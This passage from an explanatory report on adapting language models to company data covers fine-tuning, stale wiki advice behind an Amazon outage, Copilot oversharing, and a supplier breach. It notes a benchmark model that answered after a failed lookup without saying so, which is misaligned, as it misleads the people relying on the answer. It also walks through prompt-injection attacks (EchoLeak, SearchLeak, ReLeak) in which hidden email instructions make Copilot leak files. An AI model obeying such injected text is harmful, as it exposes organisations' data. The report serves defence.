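Mo and colleagues also inspected 81 answers, out of 1,500, that an automatic judge had marked as poor matches. In 19 of them the model had given the right repair in different words, and in 16 it had named a larger or smaller part than the record did. The other 46 were 17 missing repairs, 6 wrong actions and 23 wrong parts. The automatic judge was probably too lenient, because it flagged only about 5 percent of the answers, whereas human raters had rejected 18.5 percent in the smaller test. The researchers had not yet used the model on live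 claims, where an adjuster would see its recommendation before approving anything.

### Pallet's model learned to give up

Pallet's *The Hard Parts of Fine-Tuning Our First Production Model* (2026) describes a model the company put into production to replace a leading commercial model on one narrow task for one customer. Pallet fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen on records of the commercial model's work. It says the result was as accurate as the commercial model at about a third of the cost.

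The training records contained the commercial model's mistakes as well as its successes. Pallet had let that model choose a label meaning "I cannot process this" when it could not confidently classify a task. This label made up about 18 percent of the training set, more than any other. The fine-tuned model learned that this label was often correct, and its accuracy stalled at around 84 percent. Pallet then removed those examples so that the model had to choose a real category, and accuracy rose to over 95 percent.

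That is a large gain, but Pallet does not say whether it also removed such cases from the test set, which alone would have raised the score. Some freight documents are unreadable or incomplete, and a model trained without examples of declining may confidently label them anyway. It would be safer to have people review the "cannot process" examples, relabel the ones that have a proper category and keep the rest.

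Pallet also had to remove sensitive information, including shipment numbers and passwords. It replaced each value with a placeholder and used the same placeholder wherever that value appeared, so the model could still learn to connect an email and a database result that mentioned the same shipment.

The model could call other software while it worked, and running those calls for real during testing would have been slow and possibly unsafe. Pallet therefore matched each call to a similar one in the records, replayed the old result, and had a separate judge check whether the new call was correct. Pallet also ignored differences that did not affect the outcome, such as the formatting of a label.

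Pallet points out that agreement with the commercial model, the natural measure at first, doesn't prove the new model correct, and that it needed an independently reviewed test set, especially for cases where the two models disagreed. Cases where they agree also need some checking, because the new model learned from the commercial model's answers and the two are likely to share mistakes that a review of disagreements alone would miss.

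Before the release, Pallet ran the new model alongside the commercial one on thousands of live inputs, without letting the new model's answers affect any customer's work. It then moved traffic over gradually and kept the commercial model as a fallback for timeouts, malformed answers, very long inputs and other failures. The rollout was careful, but most automatic checks would accept a wrong label in the correct format. The company would probably learn of the error only when a person noticed that something had gone to the wrong place.

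### Reliability over long procedures

Pallet's first model had a simple task, and the company says that long sequences of dependent decisions will be harder. Guan, Liu and Cao (2026) measured this difficulty in *SupChain-Bench*. They built a simulated order database and asked models to explain problems such as a cancelled order. The model had to find every delivery in the order, check each one's status, look up the reason for any cancellation and then check the warehouse. Some questions took more than 30 steps.

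Each model attempted the questions with and without a written procedure. The table gives the percentage of questions for which each of three models retrieved the right information, first without the procedure and then with it.

| Model | Under 15 steps | 15 to 25 steps | Over 25 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.5 → 86.4 | 47.4 → 86.8 | 14.3 → 88.6 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 31.8 → 45.5 | 36.8 → 50.0 | 28.6 → 28.6 |
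| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.2 → 50.0 | 5.3 → 55.3 | 11.4 → 11.4 |

The procedure made GPT-5 about equally reliable on questions of every length, but the other two models did not improve on the longest ones. Guan and colleagues found that many models stopped after a partial check. GPT-5 improved partly because the correct answers came from a script that followed the procedure, so a model without it had to guess which information the examiners wanted.

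In one failure, a model used the wrong input name when looking up a cancellation reason, and the database returned an error. The model then wrote its answer without correcting the name and retrying, or mentioning that the lookup had failed. Such an answer is worse than an incomplete one that states what is missing, because a planner would have no reason to check it.

Giving models several attempts helped even without the written procedure. When Guan and colleagues ran five attempts in parallel and took a majority vote on the answer, Claude 4 Sonnet scored 75.5 percent overall, up from 39.8 percent with the procedure but only one attempt. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones should do better. It is still a useful precaution to have ordinary software confirm that every required lookup succeeded before anyone sees the answer.

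### When sales records hide demand

Complete and accurate records can still mislead a model if the company's own earlier decisions shaped them. Suppose customers want 130 units of a product each week, but the shop stocks only 100. It sells all 100, so the company records sales of 100. A model trained on sales therefore recommends ordering 100 again. The planner sees that this matches last week's figure and approves the order. Next week the shop sells 100 again, which seems to confirm the forecast.

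The record shows the smaller of two numbers:

sales = min(demand, stock)

If the company always orders what it sold last time, the next order can be smaller than the current stock but never larger. Suppose demand drops to 90 for one week and then returns to 130. The next order is 90, so the shop goes on selling 90 a week while 40 customers leave without the product. More years of the same data would not help, because recorded sales can never exceed the stock. Feedback training could worsen the problem if the company counted each approval as evidence of a good recommendation.

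An optimiser doesn't solve this either. *Integrating Large Language Models with Network Optimization* (Venkatachalam, 2025) describes a planning system for an American retailer that tracks unmet demand separately and penalises it. With demand of 130 and stock of 100, the optimiser would calculate a shortage of 30 and try to move stock from another warehouse. But the demand figure is a forecast. If it came from past sales, it would be 100, the shortage would be zero and the optimiser would move nothing. Microsoft's data centres are less exposed to this problem because its business groups file requests for servers, and a request stays on record even if the servers arrive late.

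The Chinese retailer JD.com has used a planning system based on language models for live restocking decisions. Qi, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging LLM-Based Agents for Intelligent Supply Chain Planning*, report that it cut the time for weekly data analysis by about 40 percent. The share of plans accurate to within 5 percent rose by 22 percent, and the stock fulfilment rate, a measure of product availability, rose by about 2 to 3 percent. The researchers describe no control group, so other changes at the company could account for some of these improvements.

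JD.com's plans start from past sales, and Qi and colleagues describe no correction for periods when a product had sold out, so the accuracy figure is hard to interpret. In the example above, a plan to sell 100 units would be perfectly accurate because the shop had only 100 to sell. The improvement in availability is more reassuring, since a system that ordered too little of everything would normally reduce availability.

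A company can break the loop by recording when stock runs out. The figure of 100 then means "at least 100", and the company can estimate the rest. If the shop was open for 65 hours that week and sold out after 50, it was selling 2 units an hour, which suggests demand of about 130. This assumes customers arrive at a steady rate, but some may have bought early because they expected a shortage. Online shops can also count people who looked at a sold-out product or asked for a notification, although not all of them would have bought it. Planners should see this information next to the recommendation, so they can compare it with something other than past sales.

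The other remedy is to order more than the model recommends in a few places to measure demand. If the shop stocks 150 units and sells 130, it has found the true demand, with 20 units left unsold. If it stocks 120 and sells them all, it knows only that demand is at least 120 and needs a larger test. The company should choose the test shops at random, because managers would tend to pick the busiest ones. It should also mark these orders in the records, or a later model may treat the deliberate surplus as a mistake. For perishable or expensive goods, the company may prefer to rely on stock-out records and run only small tests. A later section covers European law on feedback loops of this kind.

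## The Amazon incident and advice from an outdated wiki

In the first week of March 2026, several faults hit Amazon's shopping website and app. One involved an engineer who followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated page on an internal wiki, where employees document their own systems. Amazon's description suggests that the tool used grounding, meaning it read a real company document, and that it drew a conclusion that was no longer true.

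### Two accounts of the outages

The Financial Times first reported the faults, and Roytburg (2026) relays its account for Fortune in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. Four serious incidents hit Amazon's site in one week, and one of them stopped customers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. An internal document about the outages listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents since the third quarter of 2025, but somebody deleted that reference before the meeting where managers were to discuss it.

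Amazon replied that only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. It blamed an engineering team's user error, which Amazon's systems had allowed to spread further than it should have. It also pointed out that the Financial Times had corrected some of its first claims.

The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Amazon's denial covers outages over about a week, while the deleted phrase referred to a period of roughly half a year. An "AI-assisted change" could also mean a change an engineer typed by hand after asking an AI tool for advice.

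Neither account identifies which outage followed from the wiki advice. NDTV, citing a Business Insider report on internal documents, describes two of the incidents. On 2 March, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. Amazon's AI assistant, Q, was one of the triggers. On 5 March, the day of the six-hour outage, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders after someone released a change without going through the formal documentation and approval process.

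If Amazon is right that only one incident involved AI, the wiki advice was probably part of the 2 March incident, but that is an inference. Nothing in these reports links the wiki to the six-hour outage, in which Amazon lost more than fifty times as many orders. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon attributed that outage at the time to "a software code deployment".

Amazon then began a 90-day "code safety reset" on about 335 critical systems, NDTV reports. Engineers must document each change, have two people review it, and pass automatic reliability checks. The Financial Times had reported that senior engineers would also have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior colleagues. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* repeats this as fact, but Amazon denies it. The reported reset is consistent with the denial, since it covers changes to critical systems whether or not AI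 was involved.

Amazon's further claim that the cause was "unrelated to AI" is harder to accept because, by Amazon's own account, an engineer followed wrong advice from an AI tool. The tool, the outdated wiki page and the weak limits on damage all contributed, and a check at any of these points might have prevented or reduced the outage.

### Where a check could have stopped the mistake

Amazon's account doesn't include the page's text or the engineer's question, so the following example is invented. Suppose a wiki page explains that a delivery service loads its settings only when it restarts each night. The team later changes the service so that new settings take effect immediately, but nobody updates the page. At midday, an engineer asks the tool whether it is safe to edit a setting now and test it in the evening. The tool answers that it is safe because the edit won't take effect until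 the restart. The tool inferred this advice, which isn't stated on the page but would have been correct when the page was written.

The company could have kept the old page out of the search by giving each page a named owner to confirm it every six months and removing unconfirmed pages from the index. But owners of hundreds of pages may click "confirm" without reading, so it would be better to make updating a page part of releasing any change that affects it.

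A search can also favour newer pages. A plain search by meaning may rank the old page first because its wording is closest to the question. One simple correction is

score = similarity · 2^(−age / h)

where h is the time it takes for a page's score to halve. If h is one year, a three-year-old page with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.11, while a two-month-old notice with a similarity of 0.8 scores 0.71. The formula also pushes down old pages that are still correct, and anyone who fixes a spelling mistake makes an outdated page look new. If nobody wrote a notice about the change, there is no newer page to find.

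The answer should show how old its source is. Amazon didn't say in its account whether the tool gave a date. A phrase like "according to a page last edited in 2023" would at least have given the engineer a reason to ask the team. When the search finds both the old page and the newer notice, the tool should quote both with their dates and state that they conflict, because a blended answer would hide the disagreement.

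Wharton recommends forcing agents to cite up-to-date sources. Where there are none, the tool should decline to answer. It can't use the model's confidence to decide when to decline, because the model may be very sure, and correct, about what an outdated page says. The tool has to check something else, such as the date someone last confirmed the page or the settings of the running service.

The engineer could have asked the team that owns the service or tried the edit on a test copy. Amazon's reset requires a second reviewer, which helps if that person knows the service, but a reviewer who consults the same wiki will probably approve the same mistake.

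Finally, the company could have limited the damage by releasing the change in stages. If the fault on 2 March had reached only 1 percent of customers before software reversed it, Amazon might have lost about 1,200 orders instead of 120,000. In *AI in SRE*, Google reliability engineers Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues set a stricter rule for the tools that AI agents use to change live systems. Such a tool must be unable to take down the live service on its own, whether a person or an agent is using it.

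Amazon's emphasis on its own systems is therefore sensible, because such limits work even when nobody knows that the page is wrong. They work best against obvious failures, though, and a delivery estimate that is wrong by a day may not trigger an alarm.

### Finding the cause of an outage

Engineers also use language models to work out what broke during an outage. The evidence includes measurements such as error rates, lists of recent changes, and logs, which are timestamped lines of text that programs write as they run. These records are usually current, so they avoid the wiki's main weakness, but there are far too many for an engineer to read during an emergency.

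Meta's *Leveraging AI for efficient incident response* (2024) describes an early tool for finding the code change behind a fault. Ordinary software first cut thousands of changes to a few hundred, using clues such as who owned the affected code. A small Llama 2 model then looked at up to 20 changes at a time and chose five from each batch, repeating this until only five remained. With 300 changes, 15 batches would leave 75, four more would leave 20, and a last one would leave five.

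Meta trained the model further on internal wikis, questions and answers, and code, then on about 5,000 examples from investigations where the company knew the cause. Each example contained only what engineers had known when the investigation began. An outdated wiki page would do more lasting harm in Meta's case than in Amazon's, because correcting the page would not change the model's weights.

In tests on past incidents, the tool's final list of five changes included the real cause 42 percent of the time. In the other 58 percent, an engineer who checked all five would not have found the cause. Meta warned that the tool could mislead engineers. The company withheld low-confidence answers and made sure engineers could reproduce the results themselves.

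A newer Meta agent searches logs, measurements and recent changes during an incident. Mitra (2026), in *Teaching AI to Fight Fires*, reports that its first hypothesis is right about 40 percent of the time, a harder test than including the cause among five candidates. The median time from detecting a fault to containing it fell from about 9.5 hours to 3.8. Mitra describes no comparison group, so other improvements may explain part of the drop. For example, Meta's *DrP* (2025) describes a platform for programmed investigations that runs 50,000 analyses a day, and reports that it cut the time to resolve incidents by 20 to 80 percent.

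In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 90 failures from public datasets. Three mid-tier models named the right cause first in 65 to 77 percent of cases when they received the evidence in one package or chose what to examine. Published agents that used the same models but followed hand-written procedures did so in only 16 to 53 percent of cases. Stronger models reached up to 87 percent in the two simple set-ups.

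In one case, a shopping-cart service logged 609 refused connections to the inventory service, up from 43 before the fault. A model that received this evidence in a single call correctly identified inventory as the cause. One of the published agents can take only the steps in its built-in procedures, so it misses such evidence if the chosen procedure has no step for reading logs.

These scores probably overstate how well the models would do in a real outage. Bi and colleagues excluded failures that left no evidence in the records, and in a typical case a random guess would have been right about once in 29 tries. Meta's early tool, by contrast, had to start from thousands of changes.

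Written procedures helped in the supply-chain tests by Guan and colleagues, but outages are less predictable, and a procedure can go out of date. Meta's agent follows plans that senior engineers wrote. In an example from Mitra, an engineer revises one of these plans so that the agent checks configuration changes first, because they cause faults in that service more often than new code does. If the team later rebuilds the service, the plan could be as misleading as an old wiki page until somebody corrects it.

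Outsiders can also influence what these tools read, because web servers commonly log part of each request, including text the sender chose. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes 2025 research showing that crafted requests could plant misleading records and steer AI operations agents into compromising the systems they managed. Instructions hidden in emails exploit a similar weakness. Cleaning the records based on their structure blocked the attacks without reducing the agents' normal performance. Citing the evidence would not have been enough, because an engineer who checked the citation would have found a genuine log entry with misleading content.

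### When a person cannot check the advice

Amazon had a human in the loop, meaning a person who must approve or carry out an action. The tool gave advice, and an engineer decided to follow it. Companies often describe this arrangement as a safeguard against a model's mistakes, but people often ask such a tool because they don't know the answer, which makes them unlikely to notice a plausible mistake.

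Meta's agent used to give confident recommendations based on incomplete evidence, and engineers learned to ignore it. It now has to support every conclusion with a specific query and its result, or give no conclusion. In Mitra's example, the agent points to a configuration change at 01:17 and a jump in errors at 01:22. The engineer can quickly confirm both times, but finding out whether the change caused the errors takes more work. Amazon's tool could likewise have linked to the outdated wiki page and still given the wrong advice.

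Agreement between a person and a model does not prove that they are right, either. Mitra reports that about 80 percent of the time, the agent's top hypothesis matches that of a senior engineer working independently, but its first hypothesis is right only about 40 percent of the time. If both figures describe the same hypotheses about the same incidents, the agent and the engineer agreed on a wrong cause in at least 40 percent of cases. The agent may instead improve on its first guess as it gathers evidence. Mitra does not explain the gap, but two investigators who read the same incomplete records can easily make the same mistake.

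Careless approval can also affect later versions of a tool. When a Google engineer reports that an incident is under control, software suggests a description of the fix, which the engineer can accept, change or reject. Google adds the engineer's response to the "gold" data it uses to evaluate its agents. If a tired engineer accepts a wrong description, a later agent that makes the same mistake will score as correct.

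Papapanagiotou and colleagues argue that it is "counterproductive" to preserve manual repair skills artificially as AI takes over routine fixes. They want engineers to design the limits on what agents can do. This approach makes sense where those limits can contain a mistake. But it weakens human approval as a safeguard, because engineers who rarely diagnose faults themselves will find it harder to reject a bad diagnosis.

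An engineer can still check advice on an unfamiliar system if they can test it without relying on the tool's explanation. Google requires any system its agents act on to offer a dry run, which predicts the effects of an action without carrying it out. In the delivery service example, a dry run could have shown that the new setting would take effect at midday, even if the engineer did not know that the wiki was out of date.

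## Company documents exposed through Microsoft 365 Copilot and Fireworks AI

Amazon's engineer got bad advice because an internal page was out of date. An accurate document can also cause harm if the wrong person sees it, and adapting a language model to company data creates new ways for this to happen. An assistant may show an employee a file that the company shared too widely. An outsider may trick the assistant into sending files out. Thieves may break into a supplier that holds copies of the company's data.

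### Files that employees can open without knowing it

Microsoft 365 Copilot shows people only what they already have permission to open. John (2026) explains in the Fortune article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* that these permissions often cover far more than anyone intended. Companies share whole sites with all staff, create public links and leave group memberships unreviewed for years. Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks for companies that adopt Copilot.

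Suppose a company with 4,000 employees keeps its holiday calendar on a SharePoint site that everyone can open. A payroll manager saves a salary file there by mistake, and the file takes on the site's permissions. Months later an engineer asks Copilot, "What salary should I ask for at my review?" Copilot searches by meaning and finds the file. Its permission check correctly confirms that the engineer can open the file, because the manager's mistake gave everyone access, so Copilot answers with colleagues' names and pay.

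The engineer could have found the same file earlier by searching SharePoint for "salaries", but few people go looking. Michael Bargury, a co-founder of the security company Zenity, told John that businesses had relied on this friction to deter curious staff, whereas AI agents "don't get frustrated or tired". A small calculation illustrates the difference. If each of the 4,000 employees has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming across the file in a year, the chance that at least one of them does is

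1 − (1 − 0.0001)^4,000 ≈ 33 percent

If Copilot raises each person's chance to 1 in 1,000, the result is 98 percent. These probabilities are invented, but a mistake that caused no trouble for years could plausibly cause a leak soon after the company turns on Copilot.

In the fictional TikTok sketch in John's title, Copilot helps an employee with her goals and reveals that her job ends in February. Bargury says Zenity has seen many real cases of agents giving employees information they should not have had. He gives no figures, and Zenity sells software for monitoring agents, so it is hard to tell how common such cases are.

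Two 2026 surveys, both from firms with products to sell, give a rough idea of how many companies are exposed. Syskit, which makes software for managing Microsoft 365, surveyed 327 IT and security decision-makers at American and British organisations with at least 500 employees. Poireault (2026), in *Most Organizations Skip Permissions Reviews Before Deploying AI Tools*, reports that 76 percent of the organisations had deployed or piloted an AI tool on their Microsoft 365 data, but only 43 percent of respondents had first reviewed permissions thoroughly. In 41 percent of organisations, all staff could open some SharePoint sites without restriction, and 33 percent had files shared with "Everyone".

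Syskit's respondents were also more confident than their records justified. While 83 percent said they knew exactly who could see sensitive data, only 4 percent could produce a complete access report within an hour, and 55 percent would need a day or longer. Ninety percent had experienced or suspected an incident linked to bad settings or excess permissions in the previous two years. This is the survey's most alarming figure but also its weakest, because only 39 percent had confirmed an incident.

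CoreView, which also sells Microsoft 365 management tools, ran the other survey. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the organisations surveyed had delayed or cancelled Copilot. Of those, 73 percent, or about half of all respondents, gave the surfacing of confidential information as a reason. Palmer gives no sample size. This survey and Syskit's could both be right, since a company can delay Copilot and deploy it later, or use another tool in the meantime.

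To fix the salary leak, the company has to move the file or remove the all-staff permission from the site. To find similar mistakes without reading every document, it can list the sites that everyone can open and search those for pay, medical and legal records. It can keep doubtful sites out of Copilot's index until somebody has checked them. Finding that person may be difficult, since nearly half of Syskit's respondents were worried about sites and groups that no longer had an owner.

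Agents that employees build for one another can leak data even when the file permissions are right. Syskit found that 9 percent of organisations let an agent inherit all the permissions of whoever deployed it. Suppose the payroll manager deploys an agent to answer questions about holiday pay and shares it with all staff. If it searches with the manager's permissions instead of the questioner's, it can reveal salaries from a file the questioner cannot open. Only 22 percent of organisations had a formal policy on what agents may access.

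### Copilot summarised emails labelled confidential

Companies can also block Copilot from using material that the user has permission to read. They label an email "confidential" and set a data loss prevention policy, a rule that stops software from processing or sending material with that label. John, citing The Register, reports that Microsoft acknowledged in February 2026 that a code error had let Copilot Chat summarise such emails in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders. John also reports that Microsoft said it had addressed the problem.

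This fault was less serious than the salary leak in one respect, because the users already had the emails and nobody else gained access. But a law firm might have promised a client that no AI tool would process its correspondence. A summary may also lack the original's label, so the user could paste it into a document that many colleagues can open.

A permission review would not have caught the fault, because the permissions were correct and the error was in Microsoft's code. A customer could have caught it by putting a labelled test message with an invented phrase into every mail folder and regularly asking Copilot about that phrase. A test of the inbox alone might have missed it, given the folders Microsoft named.

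### Why outside mail makes an assistant dangerous

Prompt injection can expose internal files to people who have no permission to see them. Copilot processes incoming emails together with internal documents, and it cannot reliably distinguish the user's instructions from a stranger's.

Suppose a supplier bidding for a contract sends a purchasing manager an email with a hidden instruction to look up rival bids. The manager never opens it, but later asks Copilot to summarise recent messages from suppliers, and Copilot retrieves the email. If the model follows the hidden instruction, it searches with the manager's permissions, so the permission check allows it to read the rival bids. The supplier still needs a way to get the result out of the company, such as a link, a file or a network connection.

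An email like this would do little harm to a chatbot with no access to company files. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can change a database. They therefore describe these weaknesses as failures in how a whole system handles information and authority, and doubt that separate defences will make a system secure unless somebody designs them to work together.

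### From EchoLeak to ReLeak

Researchers have demonstrated this kind of theft against Microsoft 365 Copilot several times. In June 2025, Aim Labs disclosed a flaw it called EchoLeak, which an attacker could exploit by sending an email, without the victim clicking on anything. John notes that security researchers described it as the first known zero-click attack against an AI agent. Microsoft fixed the flaw, and nobody had exploited it in the wild, according to the techyes news item *Security researchers found a zero click vulnerability in microsoft 365 copilot*.

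SearchLeak, which the security company Varonis disclosed a year later, did require a click on a link that led to Copilot's search. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) lists emails, meeting details, private company files and one-time login codes among the data an attacker could reach. The codes are especially valuable because a thief who also has a password might use one to enter another account. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in early June 2026, before Varonis published its findings on 15 June (Daily Security Review, *CVE-2026-42824*). WinBuzzer's *Microsoft Patches Copilot SearchLeak Data-Theft Flaw* (2026) found no public evidence that attackers were using it at the time.

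SearchLeak used the same one-click technique that Varonis had earlier used against the consumer version of Copilot. The Next Web reports that Microsoft patched the consumer flaw in January 2026. The technique also worked against the business version, despite its extra protections.

In December 2026, *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) described three more zero-click flaws. The team behind it had also found EchoLeak, and took the name Cato AI Labs after the network company Cato bought Aim Security. All three attacks began with an unread email, which Copilot retrieved when the victim asked an ordinary work question. The attacks differed in how the data got out.

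| Flaw | What the victim had to do | Fixed | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Use Copilot normally | By June 2025 | June 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Click a link | Early June 2026 | 15 June 2026 |
| ReLeak, through code that Copilot runs | Use Copilot normally | 17 September 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
| ReLeak, through documents that Copilot creates | Use Copilot normally | 11 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 |
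| ReLeak, through images in Copilot's answers | Use Copilot normally | 15 November 2026 | 3 December 2026 |

Cato's researchers got data out of the sandbox where Copilot runs code, an isolated environment that, according to Microsoft's documentation, allows no network traffic in or out. Antipov (2026) writes in *Письмо даже не нужно открывать*, a report for the Russian site SecurityLab, that with the document flaw, Microsoft's own servers sent out confidential data between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the new file. An employee who noticed something odd could not have stopped the leak by closing Copilot.

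The image flaw suggests that Microsoft blocked one attack without fully closing the route it used. SearchLeak, which Microsoft patched in early June, also sent data out through images and Microsoft's Bing search service. By 20 August, Cato had reported a similar route that no longer needed a click. *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports Cato's view that "too little progress has been made" in the year since EchoLeak. Cato sells AI security products, but the reuse of a similar route supports its criticism.

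Cato reported the three flaws between 29 July and 20 August, so the image flaw remained open for 87 to 109 days after Microsoft learned of it. Because the faulty software ran on Microsoft's servers, customers could not have installed a fix themselves, but every customer got Microsoft's fix automatically once it was ready.

Cato knew of no affected customers or real attacks when it published. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because victims would have had little chance of noticing a theft that began with an unread email and used Microsoft's own services to move the data. Microsoft is better able to search for past attacks because it can examine its servers' records.

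### Defences against injected instructions

Microsoft uses filters meant to recognise injected instructions, but Faisal reports that they blocked none of the three ReLeak attacks. Filters help against known attacks and careless attackers, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99 percent of wordings and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts gets through is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95 percent. Attempts are also getting easier to make. Cato's researchers supervised AI agents that wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt.

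Other defences limit what happens after the model follows a malicious instruction. Ordinary software can stop Copilot's answers from loading images from outside the company, keep the sandbox off the network and remove outside links from generated documents. These rules don't depend on the model recognising an attack. But each new ability, such as creating documents or running code, needs its own rule, and the ReLeak flaws show that such rules can have gaps too.

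A stricter design would separate outside text from internal data. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend labelling where each passage came from and isolating untrusted passages. For example, once the supplier's email has entered a conversation, the software could prevent Copilot from searching the contracts folder until the manager approves. This would make Copilot less useful, because comparing a new offer with an old contract is the sort of work people want it to do.

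Companies can also reduce what an attacker could steal by removing unnecessary file permissions. If only three people can open the salary file, an attacker has to reach one of them, whereas an email to any employee might be enough if all 4,000 can open it. The holiday-calendar mistake would then expose salaries to outsiders as well as to colleagues.

### How thieves reached Notion's chats through Fireworks AI

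These Copilot precautions don't protect data that a company has given to another supplier. Fireworks AI runs and trains AI models for other businesses. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that it has more than 10,000 customers. One of them was Notion, which makes software for notes and documents. Hackers broke into Fireworks twice in October 2026 and stole data that included users' conversations with Notion's AI assistant.

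The companies' dates are consistent with each other. The dates for Fireworks come from Greig and from 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), a Chinese summary of the company's bulletin. The others come from Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Fireworks | Notion |
|---|---|---|
| 6 October | Finds unauthorised use of its internal credentials | |
| 9 October | Reports access to internal secrets, but no sign of leaked account or model data | |
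| 23–24 October | Attackers enter through a cloud provider and reach development machines; Fireworks detects them on the 24th | |
| 2 November | Tells Notion that attackers accessed a small set of its data | Finds only artificial test data in the set |
| 3–4 November | | Disconnects from Fireworks, then deletes its data there |
| 6 November | Warns that the attackers may have accessed customer data | Begins a second investigation |
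| 8 November | Confirms the final set of affected data | Finds real chat transcripts in it |
| 9 November | Publishes a fuller bulletin | Contacts affected customers |

The second hack reported in the news on 10 November was therefore the October intrusion through the cloud provider, not a new attack. Notion doesn't say which October breach exposed its transcripts. It was probably the later one, because Greig links the theft of datasets to the attack on the development machines, while the attackers in the first breach took account details, billing information and secrets (passwords and keys that let people or programs into other systems).

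Notion acted quickly after it was warned, disconnecting from Fireworks by the next morning and deleting its data a day later. But if the thieves took the transcripts on 24 October, they had already had them for 11 days, and the deletion could only prevent another theft.

The breach affected fewer than 1 percent of Notion's workspaces. Notion first described the exposed chats as unattributable, meaning they had no labels showing who wrote them or which workspace they came from. Its advisory, as updated on 12 November, says this only of the "vast majority" of affected workspaces. Even an unlabelled chat can identify its author if it mentions a company, a colleague or an unusual project. Notion also told affected customers to replace any passwords or keys they had pasted into a chat. The transcripts did not include the results of tool calls, such as documents the assistant had looked up, though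 its answers may have repeated parts of them.

Notion's stolen chats were probably held at Fireworks as a stored dataset, not taken from live traffic. Notion used Fireworks to sort past chats into categories for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use AI. After the breach, Fireworks suspended customers' own uploads and downloads of datasets for batch jobs and training, which fits this explanation. It would also explain how the chats could be stolen even though Fireworks said that its model-running service keeps no customer data by default and that it had no evidence of leaked prompts or answers. A promise not to retain prompts may therefore not cover the same text when a customer sends it as a file.

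*Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that two other customers trace incidents to Fireworks. At Uber, an attacker used Fireworks' valid credentials to read driver's licence data from a cloud environment that Uber had built for Fireworks, without triggering Uber's alerts. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to stored records of its coding agent's work. Those records still contained passwords, which an attacker used to tamper with a programming extension that Cursor distributes. Pallet protected its freight records during training by replacing passwords with placeholders, which would also have reduced the damage at Cursor.

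Fireworks connects the attack with "LLMjacking", in which criminals steal access to AI models and resell it while the victim pays the bill, so data may not have been the thieves' main target. Greig cites Google investigators who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a day. Notion's users still have cause for concern, since a gang looking for keys has good reason to read chats in which people paste them.

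David recommends giving a supplier only the data it needs, limiting where each key can be used and what it can access, and practising how to cut a supplier off. For Insights, Notion could have removed names and passwords before sending the chats, or sorted them on its own servers. If it had to send full chats, it could have deleted each batch as soon as the categories came back.

### Deleting the copies that adaptation creates

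A company that adapts a model soon has several copies of its documents and may forget about some of them. Deleting an original leaves most of its copies in place.

| Copy | How to delete it | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Search index | Delete the document and update the index; in a separate index, also delete every passage and vector made from it | Backups of the index |
| Prompts and chat histories | Delete the conversation, or set it to expire | Answers that users pasted elsewhere |
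| Logs | Set an expiry date, and remove sensitive text before saving | Extracts kept for investigations |
| Training sets | Delete the uploaded file and all cleaned, divided or test versions | Models already trained on it |
| Tuned weights | Delete the LoRA weights or the full model, along with every saved checkpoint | Copies on other servers, and models derived from it |

If the payroll manager discovers the salary file and deletes it, Copilot can no longer retrieve it once the index updates. But the engineer's conversation still contains the salaries, a log may hold the same answer, and the engineer may have emailed the answer to a friend. The company has to search for each of these copies separately. If it also used old conversations to fine-tune another model, it has to delete the training set and deal with the model.

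A search index needs the same protection as the documents it covers. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang warn that even its vectors can reveal information through the vectors near them. To delete a document from the index, the company needs a record of which vectors came from that document. Without this record, the safest course is to rebuild the index from the documents the company wants to keep.

Prompts and logs are easier to manage if they are deleted after a set time, because nobody will reliably review them one by one. If a service stores 10,000 chats a day and keeps them for a year, a thief can take 3.65 million. With a 30-day limit, the thief can take at most 300,000, and with a one-day limit, 10,000. But investigators need records to find out what a thief took, and Fireworks strengthened its logging after the breach. A company can meet both needs by keeping the time, account and file name of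 each request longer than the text.

Before training a model, a company often exports its records, cleans them, divides them into training and test sets, and uploads them to a supplier, which may make its own backups. Each version needs an owner and a deletion date. The company should also ask the supplier when its backups expire, because deleting a file may remove only the copy that the company can see. If the company encrypted the files with a key that only it holds, destroying the key makes every remaining encrypted copy unreadable. Copies that someone has already decrypted stay readable, including any that the supplier needed for training.

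European data-protection law may require the company to remove a record from a tuned model. This generally means training the model again, so the company needs to know which records went into which model. The customer-support case covers the risk that a model reproduces personal data from its weights.

The thieves also took unfinished model weights from Fireworks that belonged to a few customers. Unlike a stolen password, which a customer can change, stolen weights keep working. Old checkpoints are therefore worth deleting as soon as the company has finished training and chosen which version to keep.

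## Customer-support transcripts that weakened a model's refusals

Fine-tuning a model on old customer-support conversations can make it more willing to help with dangerous requests, even though hardly any of the conversations contain anything dangerous. The model may also repeat customers' personal details to strangers. The data is appealing because a company usually has thousands of these conversations, and they show how its staff answer real questions.

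Choudhari and Singh measured both effects in *The Hidden Costs of Domain Fine-Tuning*, a workshop paper at the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference. They fine-tuned open chat models with up to 8 billion weights, each on 5,000 real pairs of booking-support messages.

### One archive, three ways of training on it

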